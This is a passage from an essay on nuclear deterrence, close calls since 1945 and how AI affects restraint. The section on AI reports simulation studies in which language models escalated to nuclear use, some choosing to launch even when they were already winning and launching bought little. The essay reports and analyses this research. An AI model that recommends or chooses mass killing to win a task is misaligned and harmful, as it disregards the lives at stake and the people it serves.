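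Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, replied that case studies of crises suggest useful ideas but cannot test the theory. Someone who studies only crises leaves out the occasions when a would-be attacker considered the likely response and did not attack. Achen and Snidal concluded that the case-study tests were "so biased as to be useless".

They also denied that the theory describes what goes on in a leader's head. The two disagreed about whether leaders really calculate expected gains and losses, but thought it did not matter as long as leaders behave as if they do. They advised discounting what decision-makers report about their own reasoning far more than common sense would suggest. By that standard, Speer's and Ambros's accounts of Hitler deserve even less weight than the two men's motives for lying would imply.

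The dispute became more specific when both sides looked at the same crises, in which one country threatened another and a third promised to defend the threatened country. The political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 58 such crises and judged that the defender's threat had worked in 34. Lebow and Stein accepted only ten as real tests of deterrence, and at most two of those as successes.

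*Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) explains how such different results could come from the same history. Countries choose which crises to enter, so if a defender is obviously willing to fight, only the most determined attackers will start a crisis, and a further threat will not stop many of them.

| | Defender clearly willing to fight | Defender's willingness in doubt |
|---|---|---|
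| Possible attackers | 50 | 50 |
| Attackers who start a crisis | 5 | 30 |
| Attackers who back down when threatened | 1 | 20 |
| Attackers who go to war | 4 | 10 |

In the crises alone, the credible defender's threats work one time in five and the doubtful defender's two times in three. But the credible defender has prevented 46 of 50 wars, and the doubtful defender 40. Lebow and Stein excluded the cases with less credible threats, so they kept mostly those in which Fearon would expect threats to fail.

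Achen and Snidal were right that failures in crises do not show that deterrence usually fails. But Lebow and Stein had a good answer to the claim that the theory is only about behaviour. If it is, its defenders can explain almost any action afterwards by adding a new goal or belief. The simple model has the same weakness, because someone can always explain a leader's restraint by assuming that N was large enough. The model is useful only where other evidence limits what G, N, q and L could have been.

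The two sides were also asking different questions. Most of their cases concerned conventional attacks, which are common enough for the average to matter. A government that relies on an enemy's restraint with nuclear weapons needs to know about the worst leader it may face, not the average one. Hitler's order and Castro's letter are therefore relevant to that government even if neither is typical.

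### Who else has to obey?

The theory treats a state as one person, but a leader who decides to use a mass-casualty weapon needs other people to carry out the order. They may have more to lose than the leader does, as the officials around Hitler did. If an order has to pass through three people, each with an independent 80 percent chance of obeying, it has only about a 51 percent chance of getting through.

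In the summer of 1974, as Watergate was ending Nixon's presidency, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger worried about the president's state of mind. He later said he had told the military to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on any unusual order from the White House, including a nuclear one. He had no clear legal authority to give that instruction. Nixon gave no such order, so nobody knows whether the officers would have checked.

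Subordinates can also cause an escalation that their leaders want to avoid. On 27 October 1962, the morning after Castro dictated his letter, two Soviet generals in Cuba could not reach their commander and, without permission from Moscow, gave the order to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane. The pilot died. Several of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the missile site in reply, but Kennedy decided to wait.

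Governments sometimes hand over the authority in advance. In the late 1950s Eisenhower allowed certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack had cut them off from the president. Bunn notes that field commanders might also act without permission if they believed that using a weapon was essential. The risk grows with the number of people able to act. If ten commanders each have an independent 1 percent chance of firing without permission during a war, the chance that at least one does is almost 10 percent.

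Making it harder for one person to fire also makes it harder to retaliate. Deterrence depends on an enemy believing that officers will obey a launch order, but protection against a reckless leader may require them to refuse one. Schlesinger's instruction could have delayed a justified response as well as a mad order. It became public only after Nixon had resigned, so while it was in force Soviet leaders had no reason to doubt that officers would carry out a president's order without delay.

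## How much does the record of non-use since 1945 prove?

By August 2026 the world had gone 81 years without a nuclear attack. This doesn't prove that leaders can be trusted with these weapons, because 81 years can easily pass without an attack even when the risk is serious.

If the chance of nuclear use had been 1 percent in every year since 1945, the chance of getting through all 81 years without it would have been 0.99 to the power of 81, or about 0.44. Even with that much danger, a record of non-use like ours would have occurred nearly half the time.

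| Yearly chance of nuclear use | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of at least one use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | Almost 100% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 0.3% | 78% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

The usual statistical convention is to reject a hypothesis if it would have given the observed result less than a 5 percent chance. By this test, the record since 1945 rules out a yearly chance of nuclear use above roughly 3.7 percent, but nothing lower. Ruling out 1 percent would take about 300 years without nuclear use, and ruling out 0.1 percent about 3,000.

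The 81 years without use are some evidence that the yearly risk is low. Such a run is about twice as likely if the yearly chance of use is 0.1 percent as if it is 1 percent, so someone who thought those two rates equally likely in 1945 should now favour the lower one by about two to one. That is a small shift, given how different the risk over the next century is under the two rates.

### Why the years are not alike

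This arithmetic wrongly assumes both that the yearly chance never changes and that what happens in one year has no effect on the next. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Martin Hellman, an American engineer, thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955, although it made up only 0.13 percent of the time. Most of the other years hardly tested anyone's restraint, because no leader had a reason to consider using the weapons.

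Dangerous years also tend to cluster, since hostility between governments can last for a decade. But Kalanyos, who studied the war scares of 1983 in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, found that narrow escapes can make leaders more careful.

Counting crises therefore makes more sense than counting years, but it requires knowing how close each crisis came to nuclear war. President Kennedy put the odds of war over Cuba at "somewhere between one out of three and even". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought the risk of a nuclear exchange was one in a hundred. If a crisis like that comes once every 81 years on average, Kennedy's lower figure implies about a 34 percent chance of war in the next century, and Bundy's implies about a 1 percent chance of a nuclear exchange. Kennedy was talking about war in general, which might not have become nuclear, but neither man knew then about the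 Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba.

Dividing the one nuclear war in history by the years since gives a poor estimate of the risk. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) point out that the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear in 1945. They also note that people can look back on a long peace only if they have survived, which makes any such period look safer than it was. This second point applies mainly to a war that killed most of humanity. If the United States had used a few atomic bombs in Korea, historians would still have been alive to record it.

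The future may also differ from the past. Bunn points to nine nuclear-armed states, a Chinese arsenal that has more than tripled, and the expiry in February 2026 of the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces.

### What the estimates rest on

Hellman estimates the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1 percent a year, give or take a factor of three. He rules out 10 percent because the world has survived since the 1950s. He considers 0.1 percent too low because it would make current policies safe for about a thousand years. In that time he would expect some fifteen crises as bad as the Cuban missile crisis, and he thinks at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war.

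That last step depends on Kennedy's odds. If each crisis has a one in three chance of ending in war, the chance of war in at least one of the fifteen is 99.8 percent. With Bundy's one in a hundred, it is only 14 percent, and Hellman no longer has that reason to exclude 0.1 percent.

Forecasters give lower numbers than Hellman. Open Nuclear Network (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median participant spent nine hours on the questions. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. Spread evenly over about twenty years, that is roughly 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year, compared with Hellman's 1 percent. The *Nuclear weapons problem profile*, written for people choosing which global problems to work on, puts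 the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years at 20 to 50 percent, or about 0.2 to 0.7 percent a year.

The record since 1945 is compatible with all of these estimates, so it cannot show which is right. Officials have to act on such guesses anyway. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, explaining part of his government's reluctance to give Ukraine long-range weapons. He said that even a rise in the chance of Russian nuclear use "from 5 to 15 per cent" was extremely serious. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, but non-use was the most likely outcome at either figure.

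### Four near-accidents

A weapon can also go off, or a war begin, without any leader judging it worthwhile. Baum and colleagues collected about sixty incidents that might have led to nuclear war, and historians disagree about nearly all the famous ones.

Accounts agree that on 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. They also agree that the submarine came up that night with its batteries exhausted, among American ships and low-flying aircraft.

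Accounts differ on what Valentin Savitsky, captain of the Soviet submarine B-59, did during the Cuban missile crisis. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board, said that Savitsky ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. In the version most often repeated, this happened under water, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another Soviet submarine and was not there, told a researcher from the National Security Archive (2022) that it happened after B-59 had surfaced. In his account, searchlights and gunfire convinced Savitsky that war had begun, and he called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling and called him back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

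Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, in 1997. He said a captain in that position could have dived and used his weapons, but did not say that Savitsky had given such an order, or mention his own part. He was angry at the newspaper story, which he thought defamed the Soviet navy, so his silence is hard to interpret. The commanders' own report, drafted in December 1962, leaves the incident out. Baum and colleagues cite another account in which the submarine never came close to firing.

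Hellman suggests a 25 percent chance that the torpedo would have been fired, partly because one of the two officers wanted to use it. Two men are a very small sample, and the figure depends on the more dramatic accounts being true. But even in the milder accounts, an exhausted captain with a nuclear weapon had trouble telling a signal from an attack. If he thought the war had already started, the threat of retaliation could not have restrained him.

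The false alarm of 26 September 1983 is better documented, though its importance is doubtful. Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the bunker where Soviet officers used satellites to watch for missile launches. The system showed one American missile, then more, up to five (Sweeney 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). Petrov had learned to expect hundreds in a real attack, and radar showed nothing. He told his superiors that the alarm was false.

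Many newspapers have called Stanislav Petrov the man who saved the world. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), published by the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, asks whether his feat was fact or fiction. In September 1983 Petrov correctly judged, under great pressure, that a missile warning was false, but he could not launch anything. At least three levels of command stood above him, and any of them might have recognised the error. Soviet forces also planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on their territory, so even if everyone had believed the alarm, the leadership would probably have issued only a preliminary order to make the forces ready. But nobody knows how closely frightened leaders would have followed that plan. Relations with the United States were very bad that month because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing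 all 269 people on board.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway, carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the crews. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the device for communicating with commanders about a launch, for the first time. Baum and colleagues' claim that Russia nearly launched its weapons seems too strong. The alert reached the president, but it concerned a single rocket that soon proved not to be heading for Russia, and relations with the West were fairly good at the time.

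The most recent of the four involved a real missile. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu. It had no warhead and killed nobody. India took two days to admit the mistake publicly. Pakistan questioned the explanation and asked for a joint investigation, but India investigated alone and dismissed three air force officers for not following procedures. Pakistan did not retaliate. If the missile had arrived in May 2025, while the two countries were bombing each other, Pakistani officers would have been very unlikely to believe it was an accident.

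### Careful leaders and careless organisations

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* that nuclear weapons "induce caution all around", which would explain why such incidents end well. He cited Kennedy and Khrushchev's behaviour over Cuba and added that nuclear-armed states had never fought one another. Sagan replied in *Sagan Responds* that India and Pakistan had fought at Kargil in 1999, with more than a thousand soldiers killed, and that Pakistan's generals had dared to start the conflict because they thought the bomb would protect them.

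Scott Sagan's main objection concerns the people below the leaders. In Sagan and Waltz's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book with the same title as Waltz's 1981 paper, he argued that large organisations cannot behave like one rational person. They work by routine, their units pursue narrow goals that may conflict with the purpose of the whole, and officers in the field want different things from headquarters. A government may therefore have every reason to prevent accidents and still run its weapons in a way that makes accidents more likely.

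Scott Sagan had tested this on the American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which compares two theories of accidents. One holds that a well-run organisation can operate dangerous technology almost without error if it trains hard and has backups for everything. The other, which the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accident theory, holds that in a complicated system whose parts affect each other quickly, some failures will combine in ways nobody foresaw. Backups can make this worse by adding parts.

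Sagan found that the second theory fitted the American record better. On 25 October 1962 a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the alarm was wired wrongly, and pilots heard the signal to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear missiles. An officer stopped them on the runway.

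Waltz's argument is strongest where a national leader makes the final decision and has time to think, as Kennedy and Yeltsin did. It is much weaker for Savitsky, who had a weapon and thought he was at war. A blogger at Arms Control Wonk (2009) called the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. That is a little unfair to Waltz, who would still be mostly right for centuries if the yearly risk were very small. But he wrote that the probability of major war between nuclear powers "approaches zero", and an 81-year record is far too short to show that.

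### Luck or good design?

The French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas thinks that experts have mistaken good fortune for control. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he examined how people learned the wrong lessons from the Cuban crisis and became overconfident that governments can manage the next one. He also challenged the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he defined nuclear luck so that scholars could study it properly. The basic idea is that luck saved us wherever something other than the controls prevented an explosion, as the blocked stairway may have done on B-59.

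Weiner (2023) contrasts this with the usual story, in which deterrence "fails safe" because cooler heads prevail and technical safeguards work. Chatham House, a London research institute, also concluded that the world had been lucky, and that individuals had several times averted disaster by disobeying orders or protocol. Hellman gives an example from Kosovo in 1999, when a British general refused an American superior's order that risked combat with Russian troops, telling him, "I'm not starting World War III for you."

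Sceptics reply that the safeguards worked. Tertrais (2017), in *"On The Brink"—Really?*, argued that no incident since 1945 had come close to nuclear war. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, thought the Cuban crisis was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war. On this view, Petrov was one of several checks, and the system was designed to have a person judge the computer's alarm.

Both sides can cite the accident of January 1961, when an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One bomb went through most of the steps needed to explode before a single switch stopped it. The switch worked as designed, but it was the last safeguard left.

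The number of close calls does not settle the argument. If each of Baum's sixty or so incidents had carried a 5 percent chance of war, the chance of surviving them all would have been about one in twenty, so the average risk was probably lower. At 1 percent each, the chance of surviving them all would have been 55 percent, and at 0.1 percent, 94 percent. Bennett points out that the known cases are an incomplete and biased sample, which can give only a lower bound on the risk. Much less is public about Chinese or Pakistani forces than about American ones. But famous stories also tend to be exaggerated as they are retold, as Petrov's was.

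Safeguards are also less independent than they look, because a crisis can weaken all of them at once. Baum and colleagues describe an earlier model in which an American false alarm has to pass two conferences of officers and then a third that briefs the president, who decides whether to launch. The yearly risk is the number of alarms multiplied by the chance of passing each stage. If there are 100 alarms a year, and the chances are one in 50, one in 100 and one in 100, the risk is 0.02 percent a year. If a crisis makes people at every stage three times as likely to believe an alarm, the risk rises 27-fold, to more than 0.5 percent. The safe handling of hundreds of false alarms in quiet times is therefore not proof that one would be handled safely during a war.

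Sagan wanted to make it less likely that a mistake or a single officer could start a nuclear war. He proposed that the United States and Russia become more like some of the newer nuclear states, with very small arsenals and warheads stored apart from the missiles under civilian control. But, as Schelling argued about deep arms cuts, a small force is a more tempting target for a surprise attack. Governments that keep their weapons ready to fire accept a higher risk of accident in return for a lower risk of attack, and the record of non-use since 1945 does not show whether they struck the right balance.

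## Do AI models show restraint, and does AI weaken the reasons for it?

The leaders who held back mass-casualty weapons relied on their staffs to assess what the weapons would achieve. In July 1944, Churchill wanted to gas German cities but gave way after his planners reported against it. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could come to do some of this staff work. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Even where humans decide, models may influence the assessments and options that reach them.

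Researchers have therefore tested models in simulated crises. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared how models and national-security experts responded to a crisis between the United States and China in which they had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed with details of the scenario. Developers have since replaced those models several times.

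### Twenty-one simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models against each other: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself.

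Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from a ladder of 30 options, which Payne adapted from the work of American strategist Herman Kahn. Eight options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. The other 21 were escalating steps that ranged from diplomatic protest through conventional war, nuclear alerts and limited nuclear strikes to an all-out attack on cities. The models read unnumbered descriptions of the options. They also announced an intended action each turn but did not have to follow it.

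Payne added accidents to imitate the confusion of war. When a model chose nuclear signalling or anything above it, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the game would replace that choice with one that was one to three rungs higher. Only that model was told that the change was an accident.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side escalated to limited nuclear use or beyond. Three games ended in full nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The game continued after 28 turns in which a model had reached nuclear use, and the opponent de-escalated after only 4 of them.

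GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. In open-ended games it reached the level of nuclear use 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other two models. With a deadline it reached that level every time and won three-quarters of its games. When it was about to lose one game on the last turn, it justified a nuclear strike by writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", which looks very much like gambling for resurrection. But the games with deadlines also had more frightening storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines.

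### What the headlines ran together

*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), a press release from Payne's university, King's College London, gives the same percentage for two results. The headline refers to signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, while the text quotes Payne saying that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of games. The study reports both figures, but hinting at using a nuclear weapon is very different from using one.

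Three of the 21 games ended in full nuclear war. A blog post with a deliberately misleading title, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that a model chose this outcome in only one of them, and that model was Gemini. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower rung and an accident moved it to the top. The paper reports this, though it also describes GPT-5.2 as "willing" to reach the top rung. There were 46 accidents across all 21 games.

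Luck may also explain part of Claude's better record. Ten times, Claude Sonnet 4 climbed to the rung for threatening to destroy cities, but it never started a full nuclear war. An accident that pushed it up two or more rungs would have started one. If each of those ten choices had a 10 percent chance of an accident, and accidents of one, two and three rungs were equally likely, Claude had only about an even chance of avoiding full nuclear war.

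The figure of 20 games is probably a little high as well, because it counts every choice from limited nuclear use upwards, and two of the higher rungs are only threats.

The scoring is a larger problem. Territory moved towards whichever side had chosen the higher rung, and a big enough lead won the game. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths carried no penalty. In the simple model, G was large, L was modest and N was close to zero, so a player that wanted to win had good reason to escalate and none to make concessions. The storylines also encouraged escalation. One included a warning that the side that hesitated "faces total annihilation".

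The absence of real victims does not fully explain the models' behavior, though. The Cold War games that Pauly studied had no real victims either, but the American officials who played them brought a reluctance to use nuclear weapons into the game, and these models apparently showed much less. Payne suggests that models draw the line at total annihilation, whereas people since 1945 have drawn it at any nuclear use.

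In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay argues that such abstract games offer limited insight into real escalation. He simulated more specific wars, including one over Taiwan in 2030, and gave the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games. Nuclear first use tended to come when a side was about to lose a regional war, well before its own survival was in doubt, and it usually stayed limited. Keay found the same pattern in exercises with human players. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the model drew on much the same material as the experts.

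### One model, three levels of restraint

Jensen and colleagues, at the Washington research institute CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, tested models without any scoring. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and picked one of five responses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers asked eight models every question five times: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

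Each of the eight models recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model. Averaged over the models, 31 percent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the model was advising North Korea, compared with about 10 percent when it was advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sound strategy, since weaker states rely more on early nuclear threats.

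The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time, and in 24 percent of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five, a leader who wants that answer and asks five times has about a two-in-three chance of getting it at least once. By contrast, Churchill's planners gave him one report, which he had to accept or overrule.

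Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, removed retaliation instead. Only one side in his game had nuclear weapons, and launching them won immediately at no risk. He presented it as a board game because some models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. In the prompt, the model's leaders expected it to win, and there was no mention of civilians or morality. The model chose only the last move, after nine rounds of rising tension. Depending on the scenario, it was losing badly, level with its opponent, or so far ahead that it would win without launching.

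He tested nine models in four languages, 30 times for each combination. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each of four models launched, with prompts in English and in Japanese.

| Model | Losing badly | Level | Winning anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 → 43 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 → 90 | 93 → 17 | 40 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 53 → 13 |
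| GPT-5.2 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 |

Retaliation was impossible, so only N could hold a model back, and in the last column launching gained almost nothing. GPT-5.2 still launched nearly every time, as did three of the models left out of the table. For the models that hesitated, the language they reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. Given an English prompt in the last situation, Claude Sonnet launched 93 percent of the time when Touchent told it to reason in English and 37 percent of the time when he told it to reason in Japanese.

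When Claude Sonnet reasoned in Japanese, it often mentioned the moral cost or the millions of lives, neither of which was in the prompt. In English, too, it launched in only 1 of the 13 runs when it used moral words, compared with 11 of the other 17. Touchent thinks Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki may have shaped these associations, but he could not inspect the training data. The moral words may also have accompanied the decision without causing it.

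GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which makes it the best single comparison.

| Study | The task | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Win a crisis against another nuclear power | Reached the level of nuclear use in 64% of its games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a state on a crisis, with no score | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Win a board game against an opponent without nuclear weapons | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

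The model's restraint depended mostly on what it was asked to do. It seldom recommended nuclear use when asked for advice, but often chose it when asked to win. A government that used such a model would therefore need to worry about how officials phrased their questions, since a staff officer under pressure in a losing war is likely to ask how to win.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since these tests, and no comparable study of the newer ones seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The newer models may show more or less restraint than those tested.

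### Could AI find the hidden weapons?

AI could also affect restraint without advising anyone, by undermining a country's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways an attacker could do this. It could find and destroy every weapon, cut the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles that survive.

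AI might help most in the search for missile launchers and submarines. Armies hide road-mobile launchers under bridges and netting but also parade them in public, so there are plenty of pictures for training software to recognise them. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. To find submarines, AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and steer underwater drones.

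Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that this would be enough. Radar hardly works through seawater, the ocean is noisy, and submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. The other side would respond with decoys, jamming or faster launchers, and many of these countermeasures are cheap. An attacker would also have to find everything at the same moment, using a system that nobody can test in advance on the real target.

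The simple model shows how demanding this is. In the base example, a leader attacks a nuclear power only if he thinks the chance of retaliation is below 2.5 percent. Suppose the enemy has ten submarines at sea and any survivor would certainly fire. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each one has only about a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten. To cut the risk of retaliation to 2.5 percent, he needs about a 99.75 percent chance of destroying each one. This assumes the ten chances are independent. A breakthrough that exposed one submarine might expose them all, but a decoy that fooled the system once might fool it ten times.

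Communication networks may be easier to attack than submarines. A command bunker 700 metres underground is safe from better targeting, but its digital links to the weapons are less safe.

AI could weaken deterrence even if it never finds a submarine, because deterrence depends on what leaders believe. A leader who trusts a targeting system that overstates its accuracy could misjudge nuclear retaliation as badly as the German command misjudged the Allies at Ypres. An adversary worried about this might keep its missiles ready to fire on warning or give more officers authority to launch, which would raise the risk of an accident.

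Winter-Levy worries most about periods in which AI improves faster than rivals can adapt. Unlike new radars or missile defences, better analysis of data a country already collects would be almost invisible from outside, so the threatened state might not know that it needed to move its weapons.

### Cheap drones and mass killing

Few states have nuclear weapons, partly because they require rare materials and large factories that are hard to hide, while small drones require neither. Small drones already cause most of the casualties at the front in Ukraine, where people still pilot most of them. If software let drones find and attack people without a pilot, the number of trained pilots would no longer limit how many drones an attacker could use. Telling soldiers from civilians is one of the hardest tasks for such software, but an attacker who wanted to kill indiscriminately could skip that task.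 Some analysts therefore expect large numbers of autonomous drones to become a new kind of mass-casualty weapon, within reach of small states and perhaps of armed groups.

This would weaken deterrence by punishment more than any change in nuclear weapons has. If nobody can tell who launched an attack, the chance of retaliation is low, and a group without territory has few targets the victim could strike in return.

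There are good reasons to doubt the worst predictions. Terrorist groups kill far fewer people than they could with guns, explosives and trucks, which are already easy to get, so a lack of weapons is probably not what limits them. A large drone attack would take money, skilled people and months of testing, which would give the police and intelligence services more chances to discover it. Groups that could manage it, such as Hezbollah in Lebanon, mostly hold territory or depend on a state, so they have something to lose. Defenders can also use nets, guns and drones, although protecting a whole city costs more than protecting a trench.

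Drones might strengthen deterrence for some countries. Ukraine has used them to hold off a much larger army, and a small state that could threaten an invader's cities with them would have a cheap way to retaliate. But every extra country or group with such weapons adds another leader whose judgment has to be sound. Nobody has yet killed thousands of people in one attack with autonomous drones, so there is no record of restraint to examine.

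### Deterring AI itself

In 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed using deterrence to control the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They called the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect that a state close to building superintelligence could dominate the others, and that its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project first, by cyberattack or if necessary by bombing its data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the plan against its critics, arguing that no superpower would stay passive and that the right stabilising measures could turn the urge to sabotage into a system of deterrence.

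MAIM looks more credible than nuclear deterrence in one respect. A covert cyberattack is not suicidal, so a threat to carry one out is easier to believe than a threat to fire missiles on behalf of an ally. A threat to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country is less credible, since bombing them could start the war everyone wants to avoid.

A clear line between use and non-use helped leaders hold back gas and nuclear weapons. AI improves by degrees, and nobody can point to a moment that corresponds to first use. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, accepts the proposal's picture of the rivalry but objects that its red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* also lists uncertain retaliation and the difficulty of establishing who carried out an attack. Secrecy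 protects the saboteur, but a government that mistakes sabotage of its training run for an ordinary fault will not be deterred from trying again.

Deterrence also requires sparing those who comply, which the Allied bombing of Germany did not do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it hard to see how far a rival's AI project has progressed, so they may miss a real advance or sabotage harmless work. A state that expects attacks on its data centres even if it stays within the limits has little to gain from complying, and would do better to hide and protect them.

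The threat of sabotage also deters a government less when it places a higher value on winning the AI race. Suppose a government values winning at 1,000, and successful sabotage would both prevent the win and destroy equipment worth 100. The government would go ahead unless it thought sabotage had more than about a 91 percent chance of working. If it valued winning at only 100, a chance above 50 percent would be enough to stop it. The more its leaders believe in superintelligence, the more reliable the sabotage has to be, and MIRI doubts that sabotage could reliably stop progress at all.

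It is also unclear whether great powers would act as the proposal expects. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s, when it alone had the bomb, and the Soviet Union did not attack China's in 1969. Israel and the United States did bomb Iran's nuclear sites, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If governments treat AI projects the same way, the threat of sabotage would be strongest against countries that cannot hit back and weakest against the United States and China, which are the most likely to build superintelligence first.
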